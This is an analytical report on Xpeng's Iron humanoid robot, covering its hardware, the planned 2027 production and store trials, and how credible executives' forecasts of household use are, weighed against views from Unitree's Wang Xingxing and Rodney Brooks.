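# Xpeng's plan to mass-produce the Iron humanoid robot from January 2027 and bring it into homes

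## The Iron robot and what Xpeng announced in November 2026

Iron is a humanoid robot with a head and two arms, and it walks on two legs. Its maker, Xpeng, is a Chinese company that mainly makes electric cars. On 25 November 2026, at its yearly technology event, Xpeng presented the version it plans to manufacture and set out a timetable. Production is to start in January 2027. The robots are to work in Xpeng's own showrooms in the first quarter, with a launch planned for the second. The same week, Xpeng's co-president, Brian Gu, told the American broadcaster CNBC that such robots might reach homes within one to two years, but he attached a condition to this forecast.

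Xpeng began in 2014 as an electric vehicle maker and has since moved into AI chips, personal flying vehicles and robots, according to bdnews24.com's Bengali report on the CNBC interview (2026). It is based in Guangzhou, in southern China. He Xiaopeng (He is the surname) is chairman and chief executive. Gu's title varies by outlet. CNA's *China’s Xpeng targets overseas robotaxi trials next year* (2026), an October interview, gives it as vice-chairman and president. The car business is large but still loses money. *何小鹏：预计11月月销将首次超6万辆，人形机器人明年二季度对外发布* (黄, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports third-quarter deliveries of 118,390 cars, revenue of 24.28 billion yuan and a net loss of 870 million yuan.

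The public has seen three versions of Iron. EVMagz dates the first, which was 178 cm tall and weighed 70 kg, to November 2024. Gulf News' *Meet ‘Iron’* described it at the time as a helper for Xpeng's factories and stores. The second version followed on 5 November 2025, with a humanoid spine, a flexible skin and a curved display on its head. CGTN's *Chinese EV maker XPENG unveils Next-Gen IRON humanoid at its AI Day* (2025) called it a central element of the company's "Physical AI" strategy, Xpeng's label for AI that controls machines such as cars and robots. Live Science reported that the robot moved so smoothly that some viewers suspected a person was inside, and Xpeng's staff cut it open to prove otherwise. At that point, Xpeng ruled out household chores for the immediate future.

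Xpeng announced the third version on 25 November 2026, though much of its specification was public by September. Xpeng's release on the start of the production line had already listed the same joints and the same three computer chips. According to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Plans Global Launch in Second Half of Next Year* (2026), the aim of the engineering work did change over the year, from walking to the skills a robot needs in a paid job.

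### Body, battery and software

The new Iron is 170 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, which makes it 8 cm shorter and 8 kg lighter than the 2024 robot. Those figures come from Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026), the fullest English account of He Xiaopeng's presentation. The skeleton is made of high-strength steel and a magnesium-aluminium alloy, and a soft layer that Xpeng describes as muscle and skin covers it.

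Makers of humanoids often quote degrees of freedom, the number of independent ways in which a robot's joints can move. An elbow that only bends has one, while a shoulder that swings forwards, swings sideways and rotates has three. Iron has 76, more than half of them in its hands, which have 21 each. The hips and waist together have nine, the neck has three, and the arms, legs and any other moving parts have the remaining 22.

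The number of degrees of freedom is a poor guide to progress. Inspenet's *Next-Gen IRON* gave the 2025 version 82, with 22 in each hand, so the production model has slightly fewer. That isn't necessarily a step back, since every driven axis has to be built, powered and repaired. Gulf News credited the 2024 robot with 200 degrees of freedom on "60+" joints. Sixty joints turning about three axes each would make only 180, so the 200 was probably counted differently. A hand with 21 degrees of freedom may also still be clumsy. Xpeng lists 33 types of operation that the robot can perform, but Gasgoo reported that He Xiaopeng told the audience its hand capabilities were at an early stage.

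Iron also has more than 1,500 touch-sensing points. Xpeng says they cover over 80% of the key areas of the body, including the hands, arms, hips, legs and feet. A robot needs such sensors to feel whether a cup is slipping or whether its hip has bumped into a table or a person.

The production model will use a solid-state battery. Live Science explains that this type of cell replaces the flammable liquid in an ordinary lithium-ion battery with ceramics or polymers, which makes it safer indoors. Xpeng quotes 1.5 hours of operation from a 20-minute charge, and the robot can plug itself in while standing or sitting. At that rate, an eight-hour shift would include about six hours and forty minutes of work and four charging stops. Xpeng describes this as "24/7 availability", which one robot could not provide on its own. It is also unclear from the quoted figure whether 20 minutes fills the battery,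 or how the running time changes when the robot is carrying something. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *XPeng's IRON humanoid gets a job as a store assistant* (2026) adds an energy density above 300 watt-hours per kilogram, and notes that all of these are company figures for which it had seen no independent testing.

The robot uses three of Xpeng's own Turing chips, with a combined rating of 2,250 TOPS (trillions of operations per second). Xpeng calls the arrangement "strong edge, weak cloud", meaning that most of the computing happens on board. The robot can navigate without a network connection and can map a new place after walking through it once.

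The software that controls the robot's movements is a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. If the instruction is to put a book on a shelf, the model works out from the current image how the arm and fingers should move next. The robot makes that movement, the cameras supply a new image, and the cycle repeats until the book is in place. An older industrial robot replays a path that an engineer has fixed in advance, so it fails if somebody has moved the book. A VLA can in principle cope with that change, though testing is needed to establish how often it does.

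Xpeng's current version is VLA 3.0, and the company plans to use the same underlying design in its cars, robotaxis and robots. A separate model, IRON VLM, handles conversation and expression in more than a dozen languages. Gasgoo reported that Xpeng has collected data to train the robot in over 250 scenarios and 15 job categories.

He Xiaopeng acknowledged that Iron "certainly won't be a perfect employee." It can take a splash but cannot work outdoors in the rain, and for now it suits stable, repetitive tasks. Xpeng plans to add abilities after production starts through over-the-air software updates, as it does with its cars.

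### The demonstration of 25 November

Modern Robotics & A.I. counted seven Irons at the event. One walked on, gave a speech in Chinese and English, chatted with He Xiaopeng and walked back to its charging spot. The robots also interacted with journalists, according to TechNode's *XPeng plans January production of IRON humanoid robot* (2026). Two days later Xpeng had eight at the Guangzhou Auto Show, where they greeted visitors, guided them around the stand and explained the cars' features.

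Xpeng said that nobody was remotely controlling the robots at the event. Such control, called teleoperation, can cover all or part of a task. An operator may wear a headset and gloves and move the robot's arms by moving their own, or may step in only when the robot gets stuck. Either arrangement can look to an audience like a robot acting on its own. Modern Robotics & A.I. therefore treated the absence of remote control as a claim by Xpeng that outsiders could not check.

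Xpeng made a similar claim at the 2025 event, when it told Electrek (2025) that an earlier Iron's walking was neither pre-programmed nor teleoperated. Cutting the robot open that year showed that there was no person inside, but not whether someone was controlling it remotely.

As TechNode reported it, the assurance about the 2026 stage show covers remote control but not pre-programming. A robot that nobody is controlling may still deliver a speech someone wrote for it and follow a route engineers rehearsed. The exchanges with journalists are better evidence of live response than the speech, since a visitor can ask something unexpected, but they are evidence only about conversation. The stage routine, as reported, consisted of walking and talking and included no housework.

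The closest Xpeng came to showing Iron doing housework was a short video released on 24 November, in which the robot picks up books, pours a drink into a cup and connects itself to a power supply in a mock-up of a home. 王 (2026), in *2026小鹏科技日启幕*, a report for the state-run service Xinhua Finance, relayed the explanation that the robot had used neither a preset program nor hidden human help, and that its AI model had understood the instructions, judged the surroundings and carried out the movements. That claim is broader than the one about the stage, and harder for an outsider to test. The video is a reason to think that Iron can do these three things at least once, but it does not show how many attempts came before or how closely the room matched those in which the robot had trained.

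### The timetable, and who gave it

Xpeng's dates came out in pieces over about ten days, from two executives speaking to different audiences.

| Stage | Date given | Who said it, and to whom | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware mass production | January 2027 | He Xiaopeng, to the AI Day audience, 25 November | Gasgoo |
| Trial in some of Xpeng's own stores | First quarter of 2027 | Xpeng, to investors, 16 November; He Xiaopeng again at AI Day | 黄; Gasgoo |
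| Launch | Second quarter of 2027 | The same two occasions | 黄; Gasgoo |
| Global rollout | Second half of 2027 | Xpeng, at the Guangzhou Auto Show, 27 November | Gasgoo |
| First thoughts of homes | One to two years after success in commercial use | Brian Gu, to CNBC, in the week of AI Day | bdnews24.com |
| Broader use in households | Around 2029 or later | He Xiaopeng, at the time of AI Day | TechNode |

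Xpeng has kept to the January date so far. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., He Xiaopeng had already given investors the date of 1 January on the earnings call, and the target in September had been the end of 2026. After the company's twelfth-anniversary celebration on 5 December, IT之家's *小鹏：预计 2027 年 1 月高阶通用人形机器人进入硬件量产阶段* (2026) reported that Xpeng still expected to start in January. "Hardware mass production" is the company's own term for repeatedly building finished robots on a production line. Xpeng could meet the date with a small number of machines, since its 25 November announcement gave no production volume. The term covers only the hardware, and the robot's skills are to follow by software update.

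The accounts agree best on the store trial. Gu had told CNA in October that Iron would work in Xpeng's stores before the company offered it to outside customers. He Xiaopeng called the first period an internship in Xpeng's stores in China, and Xinhua's *Xpeng's humanoid robot IRON takes the stage* (2026) reports that the robot will be tried out as a sales assistant in early 2027.

Sources describe the second-quarter launch differently, so they also differ on who the customers appear to be. Modern Robotics & A.I., working from Xpeng's English release and other coverage, calls it a "public release". TechNode calls it an "external launch", and the two Gasgoo articles call it "official" and "commercial". The clearest description is 黄's report of the 16 November earnings call, which says Xpeng planned to launch Iron formally to external commercial customers. The report's headline shortens this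 to *duiwai fabu*, literally a release to the outside, which a translator could easily render as "public release". The best reading is therefore that Xpeng will present the robot publicly in the second quarter and offer it mainly to businesses. A later statement that about 98% of planned production will go to commercial partners fits this reading, but doesn't settle whether a private buyer could order one of the remaining robots.

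王 instead puts the formal launch in February. This is most likely a mistake in a story filed on the afternoon of the event, since the earnings call and the other accounts of AI Day all give the second quarter.

It is less certain when customers outside Xpeng will receive robots. Citing the CNBC interview, bdnews24.com reported that sales would open in the second quarter, with deliveries towards the end of the year. TecStudio's *XPENG prevê robôs humanoides fazendo tarefas domésticas em até dois anos* (2026), a less direct Brazilian account of the same interview, puts deliveries "later" in 2027. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports global deliveries from the second half of the year. These dates are compatible if Xpeng takes orders at launch and delivers the robots some months later. It is still unclear whether Chinese businesses will receive theirs before foreign ones. The plan to sell abroad in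 2027 predates the November event. Ren (2026) reported it in July in *Race against Tesla*, published in the South China Morning Post.

The date for homes is the least definite of all. *Xpeng humanoid robot makes 'ominous' public debut* (Poultney, 2026) states in its headline that the robot "will hit homes" within "one to two years", which a reader would naturally count from the interview, giving November 2027 to November 2028. In bdnews24.com's fuller version, Gu said that after successful use in commercial settings, Xpeng could perhaps start thinking about sending the robots into homes within another one to two years. If the store trial alone counts as success and ends in March 2027, that period ends between spring 2028 and spring 2029. If success means that paying customers have robots at work, and they receive them at the end of 2027, it ends between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029.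 Both ranges are for the start of planning, not for delivery. Gu's words have been translated through Bengali, so the exact phrasing deserves some caution, but TecStudio also makes a home version depend on the showroom results and found no fixed schedule for one.

On this reading, Gu's view is close to that of He Xiaopeng, who spoke of broader household adoption around 2029 or later and said it would require robots to be safe and able to do practical tasks. Gu was describing the first robots in homes, while He was describing their wider adoption. Neither executive said when households could order an Iron that does laundry.

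## Brian Gu's case that Iron will do housework within one to two years

This account of Gu's forecast relies on other outlets' reports of his CNBC interview, not a transcript. In the fullest quotation, published in Bengali by bdnews24.com, Gu counts the one to two years only from commercial success. He added that the technology was now moving very fast, and the article also reports his view that robots in the home have become a matter of time.

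In the translated remarks, Gu spoke of "these robots" just after the unveiling, so he most likely meant Iron or a successor. He also said household robots in general were a matter of time, but gave no date for that. His forecast covered the first units, not wide use, and was an expectation qualified with "perhaps." A plan would normally include a product or a start date, and the reports mention neither.

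Journalists made the claim firmer as they retold it. The opening sentence of the Bengali article says domestic use will begin within one to two years, and its headline says robots will handle housework within two years. Kitson (2026), in *Chinese carmaker Xpeng to begin mass production of humanoid robot in 2027*, writes that Xpeng expects the robots to be in homes within one to two years. Kitson places home use after the showroom phase, but does not make the timing depend on how that phase goes.

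The choice of reading matters because Gu had given a date before. According to South China Morning Post's *Xpeng says robotics industry will get bigger than automotive sector*, Xpeng thought in March 2025 that humanoids might take half a decade to become available in households, which points to about March 2030. If Xpeng starts planning for homes in 2028 or 2029, as the conditional version implies, the first deliveries could easily fall around 2030 as well, and its view has hardly moved in twenty months. On the headline reading, the date has come forward by sixteen to twenty-eight months.

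### The tasks named and the tasks shown

The chores most often linked to Gu are laundry and dishes. TecStudio's article, based on another site's summary of the CNBC interview, opens with both as part of Xpeng's forecast but doesn't quote Gu on either. They may be Gu's own examples or a journalist's illustration of what "household chores" means.

Others at Xpeng have described the work in more detail but been vaguer about the date. Live Science's *Eerily humanlike AI-powered robot enters mass production in China* (2026) reports that company representatives talked about cleaning and folding laundry at IFA, a consumer electronics fair held in Berlin from 4 to 8 September 2026. In an interview covered by humanoid.guide's *Xpeng bets on Iron humanoid robot as it widens AI strategy*, He Xiaopeng added cooking and meal preparation, though he expected simple, repetitive jobs to come first.

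| Household tasks | Who named them | When | Timing attached | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry, dishes | Xpeng, in coverage of Gu's CNBC interview | Late November 2026 | One to two years | TecStudio |
| Cleaning, folding laundry | Xpeng representatives at IFA | September 2026 | "One day" | Live Science |
| Laundry, cooking, meal preparation | He Xiaopeng | 2026 | Eventual goal | humanoid.guide |

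Only laundry and dishes have a date in years, and they are also the tasks with the least certain attribution.

The reported demonstrations include none of the tasks in the table. In the video of 24 November, Iron picked up books, poured a drink and plugged itself in. At the events that week it walked, talked and guided visitors. It had also walked off the production line by itself on 8 September, according to 闫 (2026), in *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end*. Picking up books is a form of tidying, and pouring a drink is a small part of serving a meal, so the video is somewhat relevant to housework. But picking up books is poor evidence that Iron can do laundry, because a wet shirt, unlike a book, changes shape when gripped.

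### Why Gu thinks homes are within reach

In the Bengali quotation, Gu gives only one reason for his forecast, which is how fast the technology is advancing. His other arguments come from several interviews, and he offered most of them as reasons for building a robot business, not for expecting robots in homes by a given year. Together they still make a reasonable case for the forecast.

Gu's case begins with Xpeng's showrooms, where customers wander about, bring children, stand in the way and ask unscripted questions. Xpeng controls the building, though, and its staff can help if a robot gets stuck. A mistake there might embarrass the company a little and give its engineers a useful training example, whereas the same mistake in a private kitchen could break something or hurt someone. Live Science reports that Xpeng will also put the robots in its technology campuses while it works out further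 uses. If Iron gets through several months of this with little help, that would be good evidence that it can move among strangers and follow spoken requests.

The trial would be much weaker evidence about housework. TecStudio describes the first job as answering questions and helping customers, which a robot could do well for a year without picking up a plate. Xpeng could make the trial more informative by having Iron clear cups or put away brochures, but the reports of the plan don't mention such duties.

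Gu also argues that Xpeng can reuse its chips, AI models and development tools across robots and robotaxis, which saves money and helps hardware and software work together, as 孙 (2026) reports in *何小鹏：人形机器人定价将超30万元*. The architecture Xpeng presented on 25 November puts cars and robots into a single framework, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Wants a Cut of the Global Machine Economy* (2026). Xpeng also uses the same "world model" in Iron, its electric cars and its flying-car prototypes. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to the machine's own actions, so the machine can plan a few steps ahead.

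Designing its own chips also leaves Xpeng less exposed to American restrictions on advanced Nvidia equipment than a Chinese robot maker that depended on Nvidia would be. Gu told CNBC that the restrictions had not slowed the robotics work, and credited Xpeng's experience with driver-assistance chips. He is open to selling Xpeng's Turing chips to other robot companies, which would spread the cost of developing the chips over more machines.

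The technology Iron shares with Xpeng's cars should help it most with finding its way around a home and least with chores such as washing up. Driving trains a model to recognise objects, predict where they will go and avoid them, whereas housework largely involves touching things with the right amount of force. Iron's software also has to control 76 degrees of freedom, 42 of them in the two hands, while a car's controls only steering, acceleration and braking.

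Xpeng representatives described one part of the software that is closer to household needs, a vision-language-task model (also called "vision-language-thought") meant to let Iron reason through an assignment. A request to clear up after dinner doesn't specify which plates are finished with, what goes in the fridge or what to do first. Something has to turn the request into a sequence of actions before a VLA can carry out each one. The representatives would not give Live Science details about the system, so outsiders have little basis for judging how well it does this.

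The third part of Gu's case is updates after sale. On 26 November he told Bloomberg Television that Xpeng saw a chance of recurring income from software upgrades, robot training and the data infrastructure behind the machines, according to ifeng's *小鹏人形机器人明年二季度开卖* (2026). He was talking about revenue, but if Iron can learn new skills after delivery, the first household robot doesn't need to be finished when it arrives. It might start by fetching things and learn to load a dishwasher a year later, with the owner's payments funding the upgrades.

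However, software updates cannot change Iron's hardware. Its hands can tolerate a splash, but an update won't make them suitable for a sink full of water, and it can extend the 1.5-hour battery life only by a limited amount. New skills also need training data from places that resemble homes. It is unclear how many of Xpeng's 250 or more training scenarios are domestic, and showrooms will add few examples of household chores such as washing dishes.

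### The commercial motive

Gu also thinks robots may be a more straightforward way to make a profit than cars, Kitson reports. The car business still loses money in a crowded market, and He Xiaopeng expects a far higher profit margin on each robot. Xpeng's robotics division raised more than €821 million in August, so it can pay for several years of development before households buy any robots.

Gu told 孙's newspaper that Xpeng might deliver more robots than cars in the long run. At its third-quarter pace, the company delivers roughly 470,000 cars a year. Kitson cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that all of China will export 50,000 humanoids this year. Showrooms and museums are unlikely to take several hundred thousand Irons a year. Factories could take some, but a company hoping to sell that many has an obvious reason to want households as customers.

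That motive explains why Xpeng would try, and it makes it somewhat more credible that the company will keep spending on the problem. It is not evidence that Iron will be able to fold a shirt by 2028. It could also delay a household robot for a while. If businesses pay well for robots that greet people and give tours, Xpeng may find it sensible to sell more of those before taking on the harder product.

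Gu was also speaking to financial broadcasters in a bad year for Xpeng's shareholders. TecStudio relays a report that the company's shares in New York and Hong Kong had fallen by more than 55% since January, amid weak demand for electric cars in China. That gave Gu a reason to talk up a new business. But he attached a condition to his home forecast that deserves at least as much attention as the number of years.

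### Walking, talking and using the hands at once

Gu told CNBC that the hardest technical problem was getting Iron to coordinate walking, talking and using its hands without falling over or losing focus.

Each of these interferes with the others. Suppose a 65 kg robot, about as heavy as Iron, picks up a 5 kg laundry basket and holds it 40 cm in front of its centre of mass. If the robot didn't compensate, the combined centre of mass would move forward by (5 × 40) ÷ (65 + 5), or about 3 cm. A standing robot can correct for that by leaning back slightly, but a walking robot spends much of each stride on one foot, and the basket may swing or block its view of the floor. The legs have to keep adjusting to the arms' movements, and the arms have to adjust too because every step shakes the hands.

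If the owner says "not that one, the blue one" while Iron is carrying a pan across the room, the robot has to work out what the words refer to and change its task without losing its balance. Xpeng uses separate models for conversation and movement, so the two have to stay coordinated. If they don't, Iron could stop halfway through a job or finish the wrong one.

Housework doesn't always require all three abilities at once. A robot can fold towels in silence while standing at a table, and it can put a basket down before answering a question. A slow robot that did one thing at a time might still be useful to some households. But carrying things from room to room is hard to avoid, and using the hands while moving matters most for chores. The showroom trial as described will mostly test walking and talking, and will test that combination least.

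### How the forecast compares with Gu's other statements

Coverage of Gu's CNBC interview features the home forecast prominently, but accounts of his other interviews largely omit it. CNA's summary of its October conversation with Gu mentions stores and external customers but not homes. The account of his Bloomberg interview, given a day after the unveiling, does not mention homes either. It covers the store trial, the second-quarter launch and a target of tens of thousands of robots for 2027, which Gu called a key year for scaling up and commercialising the business.

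These statements don't contradict what Gu told CNBC, because they cover the next year or so and, on the conditional reading, homes come after that. But they suggest that the home forecast was about the longer term and not a regular part of the sales plan. Launch-day coverage had a similar emphasis. *Xpeng's New Iron Humanoid Robot Isn't A Toy* (Adorno, 2026) presented Iron as a coworker that would supplement human staff.

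Gu's nearer dates are also somewhat uncertain. In early December, 孙 reported that Gu planned outside sales for the second half of 2027, not the second quarter, though the difference may again be the gap between orders and deliveries. Even so, Gu counts his home forecast from "successful" commercial use, so any delay in that first step would also push back home use.

### What Gu left open

Gu did not say how many homes he meant, and Xpeng's sales plan leaves room for very few at first. If the 98% share for commercial partners applies to 2027, only 200 of every 10,000 robots would be left for all other purposes, and Xpeng's own showrooms would presumably need some of those. 东方财富网's *何小鹏：做机器人比做汽车难20倍* (2026) reports that He Xiaopeng expects only small batches of advanced humanoids, of ten thousand to a hundred thousand units, during a period that includes the two years after 2027.

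A home version has no release date either, and it isn't clear whether it would be a separate product or the commercial Iron with new software. This could affect the schedule considerably, because new software can be installed on robots Xpeng has already built, while a lighter body or more water-resistant hands would need another round of engineering and testing.

The largest gap is that Gu does not say in the reports whether a household Iron would work alone, call a remote operator when it got stuck, or rely on one for most of a chore. The reports also give no success rate or estimate of how long a load of laundry might take. The sentence quoted in Bengali is about sending robots into homes and doesn't specify any work they would do there. Taken literally, an Iron that only greeted visitors at home would fulfil it.

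## The case for shops first and homes later

He Xiaopeng, Xpeng's chairman, wants robots in homes as much as Gu does. In a June 2026 letter to staff, he called this the company's vision, according to 孙's *何小鹏发内部信* (2026). But he has argued since early 2025 that other work has to come first, and has explained why in more detail than Gu has explained the case for homes. Some of his reasons come from an experiment Xpeng ran in its car factory and then gave up.

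### He Xiaopeng on homes, from 2025 to 2026

In February 2025 He Xiaopeng compared humanoids with driver-assistance systems, which the car industry grades by how much human supervision they need. Pandaily's *XPeng CEO He Xiaopeng Shares Vision for Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes Xpeng's similar scale for robots. At level 1, a person operates the robot completely. At level 2, the robot can balance and carry out pre-programmed movements but needs constant supervision. At level 3, it works independently in situations it has trained for, though a person may need to step in. At level 4, it teaches itself and handles complex, changing tasks under minimal supervision. At level 5, it matches or exceeds human ability.

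He Xiaopeng put the robots of the time at level 2. Xpeng was aiming for level 3 with Iron, which he thought would be enough for businesses to pay for it. Homes would need level 4, which he expected to take several more years. Most of the shops-first argument follows from this scale. Xpeng can train a robot in advance for its own showrooms but not for every customer's kitchen, and a household that buys a robot to save work doesn't want to supervise it.

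In autumn 2025, He Xiaopeng gave long timelines for home robots. Deep News' *He Xiaopeng* (2025) reported in October that he expected humanoids to transform family life over the next 10 to 20 years. On 3 November he expected robots to enter more households in the next 5 to 10 years, according to GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng officially announced* (2025). Two days later, at Xpeng's technology event, he was reluctant to give a timeline, but when journalists pressed him, he offered 3 to 5 years for industry and 5 to 10 for robots to be safe and useful in homes at scale, as Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025) reported.

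At the same event He Xiaopeng said that neither tightening screws in factories nor doing chores was the best use for a humanoid yet. His reasons, reported in GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng responds to the commercial landing scene of humanoid robots* (2025), were wear and cost in the factory and safety in the home. GMT8 Press' *He Xiaopeng talks about mass production of robots* (2025) reports that he also thought home and factory robots would have different hands, and that users might swap hands to suit the setting. If Xpeng still thinks so, the home robot may not have the same hands as the shop robot.

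By May 2026 he was saying that household cleaning and caregiving were much harder problems than the simple, repetitive jobs that robots would take first, according to humanoid.guide's summary of a podcast by The Economist. Caregiving was also one of the jobs that had drawn him to humanoids, because his father's illness had sharpened his interest in care for the elderly.

Later that month, at a meeting to prepare for mass production, he told nearly a thousand employees that robots would start going into more homes in 2028, according to 许 (2026), in *官宣！何小鹏亲自下场，搞机器人*. This is much earlier than the dates he gave to journalists, perhaps because he was rallying employees to meet a production deadline.

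He was cautious again on the earnings call of 16 November. He told investors that the challenge of the next two years was to make an advanced robot of high quality and high safety that companies could use generally in real settings (孙, 2026, *小鹏集团三季度净亏8.7亿元，机器人明年将进门店试用*). By general use he meant that one robot could learn and adapt to different workplaces without Xpeng customising it for each client. If these commercial settings alone take until late 2028, homes would presumably come later.

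| Date | What He Xiaopeng expected | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Humanoids transform family life | 2035–2045 | Deep News |
| 3 November 2025 | Robots enter more households | 2030–2035 | GMT8 Press |
| 5 November 2025 | Robots are safe and useful in homes at scale | 2030–2035 | Electrek |
| May 2026 | Robots start going into more homes | 2028 | 许 |
| 25 November 2026 | Advanced robots enter homes and factories more widely | After 2029 | 东方财富网 |

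These forecasts describe different things, so they don't form a single series. The forecasts of 5 November 2025 and 25 November 2026 are the easiest to compare because both concern wide use. Between those dates, Xpeng redesigned the robot and opened a production line for it, but the early end of the forecast stayed at about 2030.

### A year of tightening screws

When Xpeng unveiled the first Iron, it said the robot was already working on the assembly line for its P7+ car, according to McKay's *XPENG Unveils Iron Humanoid Robot, Already Operational in EV Factory*. In February 2025, Pandaily described the work as training. By November 2025, He Xiaopeng was saying that Xpeng had tried it for a year and decided against it.

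Xpeng chose to have the robot tighten screws with a drill, which it believed was the easiest human job on the line to replace. According to Electrek, Xpeng concluded that the robot did this less well than employees and would not be efficient at scale, especially on cost, because repairs and replacements were expensive. GMT8 Press reported that the robots wore out quickly at such work and that making a single hand cost as much as employing a worker for several years.

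The cost of the hand makes it very hard for the robot to save money by tightening screws. If a hand costs three years of a worker's wages, it has to tighten more screws than that worker would in three years before it saves any money, even if the rest of the robot is free and never breaks. Running the robot day and night would not help much, because it would tighten about three shifts' worth of screws a day but the hand would probably wear out about three times as fast.

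Xpeng had advertised the factory work a year earlier, so it had little reason to exaggerate this failure, and the result deserves some weight. But it covers only one task with an early version of Iron. That version had 15 degrees of freedom in its hands, according to Pandaily, and Xpeng has since redesigned the hands.

Xiaomi, a Chinese maker of phones and cars, has had better results with similar work. Its humanoid loads self-tapping nuts at a station in its car factory. Over four months, the robot's success rate rose from 90.2% to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026). The robot also sorts flexible side panels for centre consoles and folds parts bins, with a 90% success rate at each task.

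Xiaomi's figures weaken the claim that humanoids are much worse than people at simple factory jobs, although a robot that succeeds 98% of the time still fails twice as often as a worker who succeeds 99% of the time. The figures do not affect He Xiaopeng's point about cost, because a success rate does not measure how many hands the robot wore out.

The screw trial is less relevant to housework than to factory work, because folding a towel strains a finger much less than holding a drill. But wear may still be a problem in homes. A factory can keep spare hands, fit one between shifts, and weigh the cost against wages. A household would have to wait for a repair, and most have no wages to compare the cost with because they don't pay anyone to do the laundry.

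### Why a showroom is easier than a kitchen

He Xiaopeng says Xpeng is starting with guides because the demand is clear and the setting is controlled, Modern Robotics & A.I. reports. After the November 2026 event, he also told journalists that the investment will not pay off if the robot can do only a few tasks and the buyer has to provide a lot of people to look after it, IT之家 reported. Showrooms already have salespeople, who can help the robot occasionally at little extra cost.

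Homes are hard for robots more because they vary than because any one movement is difficult. Liu Shaoshan, who directs the embodied-intelligence centre (for AI that acts through a body) at a robotics institute in Shenzhen, sees the main challenge as working safely and reliably in a complex, changing home, according to *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, an article for the overseas edition of People's Daily (龚, 2026). That requires the robot to understand its surroundings, decide quickly, handle objects skilfully and recover when something goes wrong.

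Guiding customers around a showroom demands less of a robot than housework does. The robot can learn one floor plan, the cars mostly stay where the staff parked them, and much of the work is talking. In a kitchen, a worktop that was empty yesterday may have a pan on it today, and transparent glasses are hard for a camera to see.

Kitchen jobs also involve long chains of small actions. Suppose a robot clears a table of 20 objects and handles each with the 98% success rate that Xiaomi reached at one fixed station. If the failures are independent, it will clear the table without a mishap only about two times in three (0.98 to the power of 20 is 0.67). This is why Liu's point about recovery matters. A robot can still finish the job if it notices that a fork has slipped and picks it up, but it can't recover from breaking a wine glass.

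Robots can also struggle in public spaces. At a technology fair in Wuzhen in November 2026, the crowd kept a robot dog from showing how it finds lost objects, and another robot failed to respond properly. Iron could have similar trouble in a busy showroom.

In He Xiaopeng's view, people stand close to the robot in both shops and homes. He told investors that factories need skilled hands and low costs, while shops and homes put more weight on safe contact and overall design, according to 孙. If he is right, what Xpeng learns about safety in its showrooms should be useful in homes later. The June letter also proposes moving the robot from guiding customers to more involved retail jobs, such as cashier. A cashier who packs bags handles objects of many shapes, so the job would give the robot's hands more practice than guiding does.

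Other Chinese developers also want to start with businesses, but have picked ones that are more like homes. Huang Qingqiu, co-founder and chief technology officer of the robotics company 墨奇智能, told a forum in Wuzhen that the home was the end point for robot skills, not the starting point. Huang would begin in hotels and apartments, where the work is frequent and varied and the robots can send data back. Zeno Robotics is targeting hotels, laundries and care homes for much the same reason. At the fair, two of its wheeled robots stood on either side of a bed and spread a quilt together, one pausing when the other lost its grip. The company says its robots can also fold quilts and hang up clothes.

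The case for starting with businesses in general is stronger than the case for showrooms, because a robot that makes hotel beds practises a household chore all day. The advantage of showrooms is commercial, since Xpeng owns them and can begin without finding a customer.

### Wang Xingxing's 80% test

Wang Xingxing, whose Chinese company Unitree is known for humanoids that dance and do backflips, is less confident about dates than either Xpeng executive. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing on 20 August 2026, he said the industry's "ChatGPT moment" could take two to three years at the fastest, and five or even ten at the slowest. A year earlier, he had told the same conference that it would come within five years at the latest (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from*). His latest date has moved from August 2030 to August 2036.

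Wang also said the breakthrough will have come when a robot can handle about 80% of tasks in a home or another place it has never seen, using only spoken or written instructions. The robot could not be trained on the rooms beforehand or shown how to do each new job.

The test's "about 80% of tasks" could mean that the robot can do four out of five of the things people ask for, or that it succeeds on four out of five attempts. Either way, passing it would be a breakthrough, but the robot would not yet be a finished appliance. If a household asked for ten jobs a day, about two would still go undone or go wrong, and how serious that was would depend greatly on which jobs they were.

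Unitree's robots are well short of this. Wang said they were still less efficient than human workers and needed retraining for every new task, and that their movements could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters." This is strong testimony because Unitree's shares had risen 460% the day before, on their first day of trading, which gave Wang an obvious reason to sound more hopeful. But his fastest case overlaps with Gu's forecast, so a sceptic who relies on Wang has to accept that a breakthrough in 2028 is possible.

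### Brooks on touch, and a reply

Wang expects the present approach to succeed eventually. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, which made the Roomba vacuum, thinks it won't produce skilled hands. Fortune quoted him in a February 2026 headline as calling Elon Musk's vision of humanoid assistants "pure fantasy thinking." He explains why in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*.

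Brooks points out that companies train their robots mostly on videos of people working with their hands, or on recordings of robots under remote control. Such data show where the fingers went but contain little or nothing about what they felt. People depend on touch far more than they realise. One human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numbed fingertips struggles to take a match from a box and light it, even while watching closely. Brooks adds that machine learning succeeded with speech and images after engineers had spent decades working out how to capture and prepare sound and pictures. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch, so Brooks expects that more video will not make robots dexterous.

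Xpeng accepts much of this. A company spokesperson told Newsgd that stable walking was "just the beginning" and that precise handling would decide whether robots were commercially viable. On the November earnings call, He Xiaopeng said that robots need data on touch, pressure and temperature as well as vision, and in early December he said touch was the main technical problem still to solve. Iron has more than 1,500 sensing points across most of its body, while a single human hand has 17,000 receptors. The difference is large, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because a robot may manage with fewer, better-placed sensors.

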